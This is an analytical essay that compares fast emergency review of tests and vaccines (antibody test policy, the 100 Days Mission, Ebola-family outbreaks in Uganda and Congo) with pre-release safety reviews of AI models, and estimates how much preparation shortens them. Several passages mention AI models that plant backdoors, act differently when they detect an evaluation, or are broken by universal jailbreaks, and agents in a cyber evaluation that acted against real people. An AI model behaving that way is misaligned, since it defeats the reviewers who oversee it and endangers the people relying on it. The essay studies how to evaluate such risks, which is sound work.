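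In the spring of 2020 such errors could have been dangerous, because someone with a false positive might have believed they were immune and stopped taking precautions. The same arithmetic applies to a review that can block an AI model's release. If one model in 20 had a hidden backdoor, and the review caught 90% of those but also flagged 5% of the others, about half of its refusals would be mistaken. A leader who wanted to overrule a refusal could point to that figure. Reviewers would need to confirm a finding with a second, different test, as the FDA recommends for antibody results where infection is rare.

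### The Independent Test Assessment Program

In October 2021 the United States was short of rapid at-home tests. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the FDA set up the $70 million Independent Test Assessment Program to bring more to market. It grew out of RADx Tech, an NIH programme that had been helping companies develop Covid-19 tests since April 2020.

The program did work that manufacturers would otherwise have had to do alone. Its staff looked for good tests, many already on sale abroad, and agreed with the FDA on how to study them. Independent laboratories then ran the studies. In *Independent Testing to Accelerate the Development of Lateral Flow Assays*, Rao, Johnson and colleagues describe evaluating rapid tests for Covid-19 and influenza in the laboratory and in the field. By the time a manufacturer applied, the FDA had the kind of data it had agreed to accept.

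With this help, the FDA could authorize a test within days of receiving the data, and the whole process became weeks to months shorter, according to NIH's *RADx Tech* (2024). Medical Xpress (2021) reported that the first two authorizations came about two months after the program's launch. By March 2024, the program had helped 12 home Covid-19 tests get authorized, and NIH credits it with about half of the increase in US testing capacity.

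No precise figure exists for how long the same tests would have taken without the programme. In 2020 some developers waited five months or more before the FDA told them it would not review their tests, but that was during the worst of the backlog. *Our Initiatives*, from CIMIT, an organisation that coordinated RADx Tech, reports that review time for applicants fell to 35 days from between four and six months. That figure covers RADx Tech as a whole and may describe how quickly the programme selected applicants, so it doesn't measure the FDA's speed. The "days" in NIH's account also exclude the laboratory studies done before the application.

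Some of the gain probably had other causes. The program picked mature products, which should be quicker to review than new ones. The FDA also lowered its minimum for rapid tests from 90% to 80% in October 2021, the month the program began, according to FDA Law Blog's *Will We Ever Have Widespread OTC COVID Testing in America?* (2022). The blog's lawyers had suspected that the program was a publicity exercise, but they came to accept that it gave manufacturers real help. They still objected that the FDA had never publicly justified the 80% minimum. If a minimum is badly chosen, faster review also speeds up wrong decisions.

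The program continued after the shortage. According to NIBIB, the NIH institute that runs it, nine developers had used the program by June 2024 to get authorization for tests that detect both Covid-19 and influenza. It also helped the company Cepheid get an mpox test authorized less than six months after the government opened the emergency route for that disease. Cepheid submitted each section of its application as it was ready, so the FDA could start reviewing before the last study was complete. Rakeman-Cagno, Kelmar and colleagues (2026), in *Public-private partnerships are critical for rapid response to infectious disease threats*, credit the speed partly to the program's access to patient samples and its close contact with the FDA. They work for Cepheid, which benefited from the program, but they explain specifically where the time was saved.

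### How far the case carries over to AI

The antibody policy is better evidence than the Pentagon memorandum that slow review causes waivers. The FDA was short of reviewers and assigned them where it thought they mattered most. If an antibody review had taken one day and little staff time, the agency would probably have kept the requirement, and it did bring review back once it had templates and a laboratory to help. But by then it had also seen how bad some of the tests were, so the new capacity doesn't fully explain the return to review. The FDA had also believed that antibody tests carried less risk, and a faster review would not have corrected that belief.

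The evidence that preparation saves time is good but indirect. The United States built both the panel and the assessment program during the pandemic, so neither shows what a team prepared beforehand could have done in February 2020. Such a team could have stored negative samples years earlier, but it couldn't have collected positive ones until people had caught the new disease and recovered. Shuren and Stenzel still want the government to have the capacity to evaluate tests in place before the next outbreak, and NIH recommends maintaining a "warm base" of working relationships when there is no emergency. Similarly, vaccine developers can prepare much of their work before they know the pathogen, but not the final product.

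The hardest part to transfer to AI is having test cases whose right answers are known. In the patching example, reviewers could plant flaws in software and count how many the model repairs, much as the institute counted correct results on its panel. But to find out how often their review misses a model that writes backdoors, they would need some models known to write them and others known not to. They could deliberately train some models to misbehave, but those might be easier to catch than a model that became misaligned by accident. A model that can distinguish an evaluation from real use may also behave differently in each, whereas an antibody test works the same way in an evaluation as in a clinic.

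## What the 100 Days Mission prepares before an outbreak

American health agencies built their panel of blood samples and their test assessment programme after Covid-19 arrived. The 100 Days Mission aims to do this kind of work before the next pandemic. The UK launched the mission in 2021, and the G7 leaders endorsed it that year at their summit in Carbis Bay, England. The G20 and the US government also backed it.

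The mission's plan for vaccines comes from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international organisation that funds vaccine development. CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) draws on interviews with 46 people from vaccine companies, regulators and other organisations. Under this plan, a vaccine counts as ready once it can receive a first authorisation and be manufactured at scale.

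### Where the 326 days went

The fastest Covid-19 vaccine came from Pfizer and BioNTech. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and the UK authorised the vaccine on 2 December, 326 days later. By then the world had recorded 1.6 million deaths from Covid-19.

The companies took 103 days to reach their first human volunteer. Early trials, which test safety and dose, took another 95 days. The remaining 128 days covered the Phase III trial, the application and the official review. A Phase III trial is a large study that compares how many people fall ill with and without the vaccine.

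CEPI found that filing, review and approval together took less than a month for the first Covid-19 vaccines, compared with about 12 months for earlier vaccines, partly because regulators read data as they arrived. That was less than a tenth of the 326 days, while human trials took about 60%. If the regulator had approved the vaccine on the day the companies applied, people would have had it less than a month sooner.

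When people complain that a review is slow, they may mean that officials take a long time to read the evidence or that the evidence takes a long time to produce. Adding reviewers mainly speeds up the reading. These two delays are harder to separate at an AI release gate, because the evaluators often produce the evidence themselves by running the tests.

Vaccine developers saved a lot of time in 2020 without weakening the evidence. Traditional vaccine development includes about 12 months of waiting between steps for handovers and committee meetings. CEPI found that developers cut this to less than three weeks. Pfizer finished cleaning its trial data within 22 hours of the last entry, a job that typically takes three to six weeks.

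Companies also did steps in parallel that they normally do in sequence. AstraZeneca began commercial-scale manufacturing in early summer 2020, before it knew whether the vaccine worked. If regulators had refused the vaccine, the company and its funders would have lost money, but nobody outside the trials would have received it. An AI developer could similarly reserve servers and train hospital staff while reviewers are still testing the model.

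### From 326 days to 100

CEPI estimates that a developer that combined the best existing practices could get a vaccine authorised in about 250 to 300 days. The estimate assumes that the developer has already worked on a related virus and that regulators still require a Phase III trial. The 100-day plan allows about 30 days to make a candidate vaccine, 60 to gather evidence and 10 to file for approval.

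| Stage | Best existing practice | 100-day plan |
|---|---|---|
| Design and make a candidate | 5–7 weeks | about 5 weeks |
| Early human trials | 13–15 weeks | mostly done beforehand, on a similar vaccine |
| Final evidence before authorisation | 15 weeks, measuring efficacy | about 8 weeks, measuring safety and immune response |
| Filing and review | 3 weeks | about 1 week |
| Total | 36–40 weeks (252–280 days) | about 14 weeks (98 days) |

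By these figures, doing the early trials beforehand saves roughly 13 to 15 weeks, and faster manufacturing and filing save roughly another two to four. If developers did all this but still ran a 15-week efficacy trial, the vaccine would take about 21 weeks, or 147 days. To reach 100 days, they would have to shorten or replace the efficacy trial.

Preparation therefore accounts for most of the time saved, and a change in the evidence accounts for the last seven weeks or so. The balance would be different for a rarer disease, because an efficacy trial has to continue until enough people have fallen ill. Covid-19 was spreading so widely in 2020 that this took only about four months.

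Vaccines for many outbreaks would take longer than 100 days even with good preparation. In *Fast-Tracking Vaccine Manufacturing*, Kim, Sabet-Azad and colleagues at CEPI (2025) expect to meet the target only when developers already have a well-understood candidate with known doses and safety. They estimate at least 150 to 180 days for a virus that is merely related to one developers have studied, and at least 200 to 230 days for an unfamiliar virus.

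### The five prerequisites

CEPI lists five things the world would need before an outbreak, including a library of prototype vaccines. Fewer than 30 virus families cause disease in humans, and developers would make and test vaccines against representative viruses from the most dangerous families. They would use platforms such as mRNA, which let them change a vaccine's target and keep most of the rest. In an outbreak, they could adapt the closest prototype, perhaps designing the new version in two days, and regulators would already have safety data on the unchanged parts.

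Moderna benefited from this kind of groundwork in 2020. It had already studied MERS, a related coronavirus, and it produced its first vaccine batches 42 days after scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus. The main drawback of a vaccine library is its cost, since many of the vaccines would target viruses that never cause a pandemic.

Trial sites also need to be ready. CEPI wants a network on every continent with trained staff, standard protocols, laboratories and lists of willing volunteers. Pfizer's long-standing partnership with the research company ICON helped it recruit more than 44,000 people at 153 sites. Keeping such a network open between pandemics takes money and a steady supply of ordinary trials.

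The third item on the list is finding earlier signs of immunity. A full immune response normally takes 14 to 21 days to appear. Researchers would like to find something in the blood that predicts protection sooner, and to have regulators agree in advance to accept it. CEPI acknowledges that this will require new discoveries, because scientists do not yet understand the immune system well enough.

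For manufacturing, CEPI proposes "warm" factories, which stay in use between outbreaks and can switch to a new vaccine within days or weeks. Their owners would agree to reserve capacity, stock raw materials and practise transferring production between sites. CEPI thinks a manufacturer could then produce and check a first batch of mRNA vaccine within five weeks. Patent disputes could still cause delays, as could export bans by countries that want to keep scarce supplies.

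Finally, countries need to detect outbreaks early and agree beforehand on what should trigger a global alert. CEPI warns that a government may keep quiet for fear that others will close their borders. The 100 days begin only when somebody recognises the threat, so developers could meet the target and still be too late. A deadline for emergency AI reviews would also need an agreed starting point, because a developer may not submit its model until weeks after the emergency begins.

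### Authorising a vaccine before anyone knows its efficacy

Under the 100-day plan, regulators would authorise a vaccine once blood tests showed a good immune response and there was enough safety data. Regulators would not yet know how many infections it prevented. The first doses would go to the people at highest risk, who have the most to gain. Efficacy studies would continue, and regulators would extend the authorisation to other groups as results came in.

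This combines an expedited review with a partial review after release. Regulators can still refuse the vaccine at the start, but they only get the most direct evidence of whether it works after people outside the trials have received it.

CEPI defends the plan partly by citing precedents. Regulators already approve each year's updated flu vaccines in much this way. Russia, India and China also approved some Covid-19 vaccines early on immune-response data, which CEPI notes caused no evident harm. However, no regulator that the World Health Organization (WHO) treated as stringent did the same, and a lack of evident harm is little evidence of how well a vaccine works. China's first such approval also came 193 days after the virus's sequence was available, so skipping the efficacy data was not enough by itself to meet the 100-day target.

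CEPI would reserve the fast route for very grave outbreaks, such as those of a disease that spreads easily and kills many of the people it infects. It wants experts to study the risks thoroughly before a pandemic, and nobody to use the route unless scientific advances have removed the most serious risks and regulators have adapted their procedures. It would also require developers to run large trials alongside the early, limited use.

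*Alternative approaches to phase III clinical trials for vaccine efficacy and licensure* (de Moerlooze, Allen and colleagues, 2026), a report on a meeting of regulators, companies and researchers, describes how such substitutes for efficacy data have performed. British regulators approved a vaccine against meningococcal C disease on antibody data alone, and later studies found it highly effective. Hepatitis B vaccines were another success. The approach failed with the antiviral drug tecovirimat, which regulators approved on the basis of animal studies but which did not show a benefit in randomised trials during the mpox outbreak. Tecovirimat is a treatment and its evidence came from animals, so it is not a direct test of CEPI's plan, but it shows that a substitute measure can mislead regulators.

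Phil Krause, a vaccine consultant who spoke at the meeting, disputes the assumption that efficacy trials are too slow for outbreaks. If a vaccine prevents 85% to 95% of cases, a trial can show this after relatively few infections. Validating an immune marker may take longer, because researchers need to compare vaccinated people who fell ill with those who did not. When a vaccine works very well, too few vaccinated people may fall ill to make the comparison.

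Krause's example is a trial in Guinea during the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic. Researchers randomised 98 clusters of people who had been near an Ebola patient, vaccinating some clusters at once and others 21 days later. From day 10 on, nobody in the immediate group developed Ebola, while the delayed group had ten cases. The trial missed its planned statistical threshold, but further analyses agreed with the result, and the findings helped get the vaccine licensed around the world. Earlier trials in Liberia and Sierra Leone had produced no useful efficacy data, partly because cases were declining. An efficacy trial can therefore be fast, but only where enough people are still catching the disease.

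Early authorisation can also make the missing evidence harder to get later. The delayed vaccination in Guinea was ethical because no proven vaccine existed, and Krause notes that researchers could not withhold a licensed one in the same way. Studies after approval depend on people using the vaccine. Regulators approved several Covid-19 vaccines on condition that the makers study their effectiveness, but so few people received them that the studies were impossible.

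Reviewers of AI models may also turn to substitutes for direct evidence when time is short. In the patching example, the direct evidence would be how the model's patches behave in real networks over several months. A quicker substitute might be the model's score on planted flaws, or a pattern in its internal activity that researchers associate with deception. Either would be hard to validate without models already known to be misaligned.

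### Uganda, 2025: a trial in four days

A large outbreak in Uganda in 2022 tested preparation for Sudan virus, a relative of the Ebola virus with no licensed vaccine. *From reactive trials to regional vaccine sovereignty* reports 164 cases and 77 deaths. Three candidate vaccines arrived about 80 days after Uganda declared the outbreak, according to *Filovirus vaccines as a response paradigm for emerging infectious diseases*, but the outbreak ended before anyone could receive them.

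The Ugandan researchers kept their preparations in place, as Muttamba, Bosa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Implementing an intra outbreak ring vaccination clinical trial for Sudan Ebola virus*. Doses of one candidate vaccine stayed in cold storage in the country. The trial plan already had ethical and regulatory approval from 2022, and the team had kept it up to date. The team also had trained staff and a working data system, and stayed in regular contact with WHO and the health ministry, which sponsored the trial.

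Uganda declared a new outbreak on 30 January 2025, and the team called up its trained staff the same day. The next day they took a refresher course, and the ethics and regulatory authorities cleared the trial. On the second day the team rehearsed the procedure. The vaccine arrived on the third day, after the manufacturer helped check from temperature records that it was still sound. The team enrolled the first participant on the fourth day, 3 February.

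The team had up to 100 staff in six field groups. Makerere University Lung Institute, which ran the trial, paid the early costs until the sponsors' money arrived. This avoided a delay that more doctors or more vaccine would not have prevented.

The trial's design was similar to the one in Guinea. When doctors confirmed a case, the team traced everyone who had been in contact with the patient in the previous 21 days. These contacts formed a "ring", and the researchers randomly chose whether to vaccinate each ring at once or 21 days later. If the vaccine worked, fewer people would fall ill in the rings vaccinated at once.

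IAVI (2025), the nonprofit that supplied the vaccine, reported at least 17 rings. But the outbreak had only 14 cases and four deaths, and the team formed the rings around some of those patients. Swati Gupta of IAVI had warned in Global Health NOW's *Launching a Vaccine Trial During an Ebola Outbreak* (2025) that a quickly contained outbreak might be too small to show whether the vaccine worked.

A rough calculation suggests that it was. Suppose half of the 98 clusters in Guinea were in the delayed group. Ten cases among 49 clusters is about one case for every five clusters. At that rate, the eight or nine delayed rings in Uganda would have had about two cases in total. If the immediate group had none, the vaccine might have worked perfectly, but even with an ineffective vaccine, two independent cases would both fall in the delayed group about one time in four.

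No efficacy results appear to have been published. The September 2026 account by Muttamba and colleagues covers only the launch, and *Five Hot Topics in Tropical Medicine* describes the trial's full findings as unpublished. The team added a smaller study of safety and immune response, which could still be informative because it does not depend on how many people fell ill.

Uganda's two outbreaks are strong evidence that preparation can remove delays before testing begins. Both involved the same virus and one of the same vaccines, but the doses took about 80 days to arrive in 2022, while in 2025 the team had them on the third day. The fast approval may be harder to reproduce for AI. Ugandan authorities could clear the trial in a day because they had already examined the same plan for the same vaccine, whereas AI reviewers would often have to assess a model that did not exist when officials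 approved the test plan.

### Bundibugyo, 2026: a harder test

On 17 May 2026 WHO declared an international emergency over an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of Ebola, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The virus had no approved vaccine, and the candidates had only limited data from animal and laboratory studies.

Some of the preparation worked well. Within three days CEPI had activated six networks of laboratories, manufacturers, trial experts and others. CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) reports that the Serum Institute of India, once it had the essential materials, took two weeks to make enough of an Oxford University vaccine for a first trial. Volunteers received the first doses 80 days after health authorities reported the first case, according to *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie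 and Kelland, 2026). This took more than twice as long in the West African Ebola epidemic.

Even so, the first volunteers received their doses about ten weeks after the emergency declaration, compared with about five in the 100-day plan. CEPI attributes part of the delay to paperwork and logistics. Laboratories had blood samples from survivors, for example, but moving them required cross-border agreements that nobody had negotiated beforehand. Lack of access to patient samples had also delayed Covid-19 tests in 2020. CEPI now wants such agreements in place before an outbreak and wants regulators and other partners to hold simulation exercises together.

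*Ebola at 100 Days* (Cullinan, 2026) reported that the Bundibugyo outbreak had caused more than 5,515 confirmed cases and 2,642 deaths by day 100, 25 August. Two vaccines designed for the virus were in early human trials by then, but neither had reached an efficacy trial. Diagnostic tests were further along, and WHO had listed three for emergency use. Researchers had also enrolled 200 patients in a trial of two treatments within 14 weeks (International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus*, 2026).

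The vaccine efficacy trial took much longer to start than the one in Uganda. On 13 October it was still waiting for ethical and regulatory approval, according to CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026). It began later that month with Ervebo, a vaccine licensed against a related virus. The Oxford vaccine joined on 30 November, 197 days after the emergency declaration. By then the DRC had confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). Some of the extra delay was outside the planners' control, since this outbreak was far larger and was in a region affected by conflict.

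By the end of November the Serum Institute had made about 620,000 doses of the Oxford vaccine, so manufacturing was no longer the main obstacle to wider use. The vaccine still lacked evidence that it worked. Health authorities had not authorised it on immune-response data, perhaps with good reason, since CEPI had admitted in August that "we remain unable to rapidly measure an immune response". The 100-day plan depends on such measurements, which were not ready for Bundibugyo.

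Health authorities made one exception for people at high risk. WHO's advisers had not favoured Ervebo in May, but they recommended testing it after new data suggested it might protect against Bundibugyo. In August an international group released 70,000 doses to the DRC, 20,000 for a trial and 50,000 for frontline and health workers. Africa's public health agency recommended using it for frontline workers as part of a study, although its experts had found no reliable evidence that it prevented the disease. This resembles the early, limited use that CEPI proposes, except that doctors already knew a lot about Ervebo's safety from its use against Ebola.

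Lurie and Kelland, who both work for CEPI, conclude that the faster response did not change the course of the epidemic. They also point out that contact tracing was too weak to support an effective vaccination campaign, so even an authorised vaccine would have been hard to get to the right people.

### What 100 days would be worth, and who pays

The best-known estimate is that the mission would have prevented more than 8.3 million deaths from Covid-19. *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (Rodriguez-Rincon, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure along with savings of $1.4 trillion in lost productivity and $63 billion in hospital costs. In the same publication, CEPI's chair Jane Halton puts the economic saving at $13 trillion, presumably because that figure counts more kinds of loss.

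The estimate assumes that vaccines would have been available within 100 days, so it measures the benefit of meeting that target but not the chance of meeting it. It also depends on how quickly people would have received the doses. Countries had recorded only 1.6 million deaths before the first vaccine was authorised, so even if the true number was several times higher, many of the deaths in the estimate must have come later. An earlier vaccine could have prevented those only if manufacturers had made enough doses and health workers had given them quickly. Under CEPI's plan, the first authorisation would cover only high-risk groups. A vaccine authorised on immune-response data might also have worked less well than the ones people eventually received.

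The mission was some way from its goal before the Bundibugyo outbreak began. In January 2026, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) judged the 100-day target "not yet achievable in many areas". Research funding for tests, treatments and vaccines fell again in the 2024 financial year, and the United States, the UK, Germany and France cut their support further in 2025. The United States closed its antiviral drug discovery centres and Project NextGen, a federal programme for new Covid-19 vaccines and treatments. The secretariat also found that systems for starting a rapid response remained "under-tested".

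Funding also fell short during the emergency, when African and WHO officials sought $518 million for the Bundibugyo response but only $333 million had been paid out by late August. Lurie and Kelland wrote that CEPI needed another $128 million to keep its vaccine work on schedule. Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues found that health services and armed forces already have many of the capabilities the mission needs, but that governments have not funded, connected or practised them well enough to use them quickly.

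The secretariat is temporary. In January it expected to close in March 2027, but it has since given the end of February as the date. It plans to hand its tracking of tests, treatments and vaccines to a successor, which it had not announced as of August.

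## Prepared evaluation suites for AI models

Reviewers of AI models could prepare for an emergency much as Uganda's vaccine researchers did before the 2025 outbreak. The time this saves depends on which review steps require the model itself.

### The steps of a review

Before a review can start, outside evaluators need a contract that sets what they may see, what they may publish and who may edit their findings. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on deeper access, and Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR had kept the right to tell readers it had done so. Negotiating such terms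 during a cyberattack could take longer than the tests.

A standing relationship with a developer does not guarantee testers access to a particular model. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), though it did give it to similar American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, says this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that testers who arrive after launch miss the period when the developer can still change the safeguards.

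Reviewers also need a secure connection, so that nobody steals the model and the model can't reach systems outside the test. The simplest kind is an API, a link to a model that stays on the developer's servers, but studying the model's internals requires more access. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes the risks of different kinds of access to closed models and ways to reduce them.

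Dangerous tests also need a secure environment. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people, and it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the repairs: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a rethink of test design. AISI resumed most of its evaluations around 1 October. If the patching emergency had come in September, reviewers would have lacked some of the most relevant tests.

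Next, the reviewers choose tests to suit the dangers. In the patching example, they would test whether the model repairs software correctly, whether it leaves backdoors, and how much it would help an attacker who got hold of it.

Software then runs the automated tests, giving the model many tasks and scoring its answers. Reviewers often need a second version of the model without safeguards, because refusals can hide what the model can do. For this reason, Anthropic ran several of its biological tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model.

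Human experts look for problems that fixed tasks would miss. Anthropic had specialists try to develop catastrophic biological and chemical scenarios with the model's help and score its contribution from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. If a review relied on a single expert to save time, its result could therefore depend on which expert was chosen.

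Expert probing also takes longer as safeguards improve. AISI's testers needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, but several hours for a later generation of models, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

The analysts then interpret the scores. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 at diagnosing real engineering faults at Anthropic, although the company's staff found it somewhat more useful for such work. Anthropic suspects that the newer model ran shorter investigations in this test. An analyst in a hurry might have reported that the model was less capable.

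Finally, someone compares the findings with the thresholds and decides whether to release the model, restrict it or refuse it.

### How long recent reviews took

Developers and evaluators sometimes disclose how long a tester had access to a model before release. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen compiled such figures with an AI model and spot-checked them. The table combines some of these figures with METR's figures for Opus 5.5 and those in METR (2026) for Mythos 5.1. The group SecureBio tests for biological risks.

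| Model and release date | Reviewer | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
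| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

These periods are short by the field's own standards. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and test methods, and an evaluation standard called AEF-1 gives a similar figure for substantially new systems. GPT-5's testing may have come close to that, since METR received a first version four weeks before release. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator* (2025), one developer's entry lists nine outside testing groups, and the longest unbroken access any of them had was between two and three weeks.

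Several testers have said they had too little time. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR thought a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that limited time, access and information can make outside evaluations less rigorous.

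Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It had received two versions of the model, 12 and 10 days before launch, and expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop. Apollo might have been able to do some of that work in advance, but it could not have designed any experiments prompted by the model's behaviour until it saw the model.

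The short reviews also do not prove that good preparation makes a fast review possible, because many of them were narrow. METR used five tasks to review Opus 5.5 and assessed only whether the model would speed up AI research, not its alignment. Its assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. A reviewer can finish quickly when the developer has done most of the testing, but then has to trust the developer's results.

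### What reviewers can prepare

Contracts are probably the easiest part to prepare. Before an emergency, a developer and an agency can agree on confidentiality, publication and liability, leaving only the model's name to fill in. They can also build and test the secure connection, including access to a version of the model without safeguards.

Much of the software already exists. AISI maintains a toolkit called Inspect for running tests, and in June 2026 it began publishing more of the software behind its evaluations. But the software needs upkeep. Anthropic recently updated a virology test to work with newer models' settings for how long to think. With the update, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter, but an agency that discovered them during an emergency would have to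 spend time finding the cause.

Reviewers can write tasks in advance and keep them unpublished so that developers can't train models on them. For the patching example, they could prepare copies of hospital and bank systems with known faults. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes a similar central store of tests for the US Defense Department, along with simulations of the conditions in which particular commands would use AI. The Pentagon could use such a store to test a model within its 30-day target for deployment. Testing advanced models can cost millions of dollars, according to the memo.

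Human baselines show how well people do on the same tasks as a model, which helps reviewers judge whether the model's score is alarming. They are among the slowest parts of an evaluation suite to produce. Since 2018, Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company that works with Anthropic, has given one RNA sequence design challenge to 57 skilled people. An emergency team could not collect that data in a week, but any later review can reuse it.

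Agencies can also set thresholds before they see the results. Anthropic counts a score above 0.80 on its two long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Other thresholds are vaguer. Teams of biologists had 16 hours to complete a task with the next version, Mythos 5.2, and graders estimated that their work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that Mythos 5.2 fell short of Anthropic's higher biological threshold but wanted to know what number would have crossed it. If reviewers have to choose that number during an emergency, they will face pressure to pick a convenient one.

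Report templates save less time, but they help officials find the main result quickly and see which tests the reviewers left out. The automated runs, expert probing, most of the analysis and the decision require the actual model.

### From 50 days to 13

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an unprepared agency does each step in turn. It takes 10 days to arrange access, 15 to build tests, seven to run them, 10 for expert probing, five for analysis and three to decide:

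10 + 15 + 7 + 10 + 5 + 3 = 50 days

A prepared agency uses its existing contract and gets access in a day. It spends two days choosing tests and adapting them to the model. Then it starts the automated runs and the expert probing together, which takes seven days, and finishes with two days of analysis and one for the decision:

1 + 2 + 7 + 2 + 1 = 13 days

| Step | Unprepared | Prepared | What the agency has ready |
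|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 10 days | 1 day | contract, secure connection |
| Tests | 15 days | 2 days | software, unpublished tasks, human baselines |
| Automated runs | 7 days | alongside probing | reserved computing power |
| Expert probing | 10 days | 7 days | scoring rules, familiar tools |
| Analysis | 5 days | 2 days | thresholds, report template |
| Decision | 3 days | 1 day | a named official, agreed rules |
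| Total | 50 days | 13 days | |

Preparation saves 37 days. Access and test-building account for 22 of them, and running the automated tests alongside the probing saves another seven. The other eight come from faster probing, analysis and decision-making.

The length of the prepared review is:

total = access + tests + the longer of (automated runs, expert probing) + analysis + decision

This formula shows where more money would help. Extra computing power might cut the automated runs from seven days to three, but the review would still take 13 days because expert probing would still take seven.

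Hiring more experts would lower that floor by a limited amount. Suppose three of the seven days of probing go on separate searches that a larger team could divide up, and the other four go on following leads, where each discovery suggests what to try next. Doubling the team would shorten the probing to five and a half days. No number of experts could get it below four, so the whole review would still take at least ten days.

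The 13 days also include no time for repairs and retesting. If the experts find a serious fault, the developer may repair it and resubmit the model. With two days for the repair and three for new tests, the review takes 18 days. An agency that promised 13 days would then have to miss its deadline, refuse the model, or approve a repair it had not checked.

In the patching example, 13 days is much better than 50 but still a long time for hospitals under attack. A minister willing to wait only three days would still want a waiver. To finish in that time, reviewers would need to have examined some version of the model before the attack.

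### Reusing an earlier review

When a developer modifies a model that reviewers have already examined, the reviewers can find out what has changed and test only what the change could affect. Such a review might take three days, again using invented numbers: half a day to compare the two versions, two days for tests and expert probing, and half a day to analyse the results and decide.

Anthropic already does some of this. Its August 2026 risk report covered its existing models and based its argument about misalignment on a series of numbered claims. For Mythos 5.1, the company reviewed those claims, updated some and left claims 5 to 8 unchanged. It may also skip expensive studies with human participants for a model that doesn't advance the frontier, since the results would be unlikely to change the assessment.

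Some test results can be reused more safely than others. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. The two have different safeguards but identical weights, so tests of what the underlying model can do apply to both. But reviewers who had approved Fable could not assume that Mythos was safe to release widely, because it would lack some of the safeguards they had tested.

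An agency could prepare for emergencies by fully reviewing every frontier model when its developer finishes it, whether or not a release is planned. In its August report, Anthropic described two models it has no plans to release publicly. Officials might ask for such a model in a crisis, and outsiders might never have tested it.

Small changes can still invalidate an earlier review. In an older account of its methods, AISI lists changes that may call for new tests, including fine-tuning (further training on selected material), new tools such as web search, and longer context windows, which let a model take in more text at once. The list also includes outside developments, such as a newly discovered way to get around safeguards, which makes the old results out of date even though the model hasn't changed.

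Suppose reviewers have approved the patching model to suggest repairs to human engineers. During the attack, the developer lets it install the repairs itself. The weights are identical and the software change may be a few lines long, but a backdoor that an engineer might have noticed would now be installed in thousands of hospitals without human review. Reviewers would need to test how the model behaves when it can install repairs, and three days might not be enough.

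Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so training it on hospital software could affect its behaviour in other areas. Reviewers should rerun a sample of tests that seem unrelated to the fine-tuning, and return to a full review if the results change unexpectedly.

Small updates can also add up to a large change. If a full review is required only when an update lowers a safety score by more than two points, ten updates could lower it by 20 points without a full review. Comparing each version with the last one that had a full review, not just the previous version, would prevent this.

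Current practice already leaves gaps between the tested model and the released one. METR (2026) examined an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 and dated its observations to 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the model's release on 9 November. An emergency review would need to record which version the evaluators tested and confirm that the hospitals receive the same one.

### The limits of prepared tests

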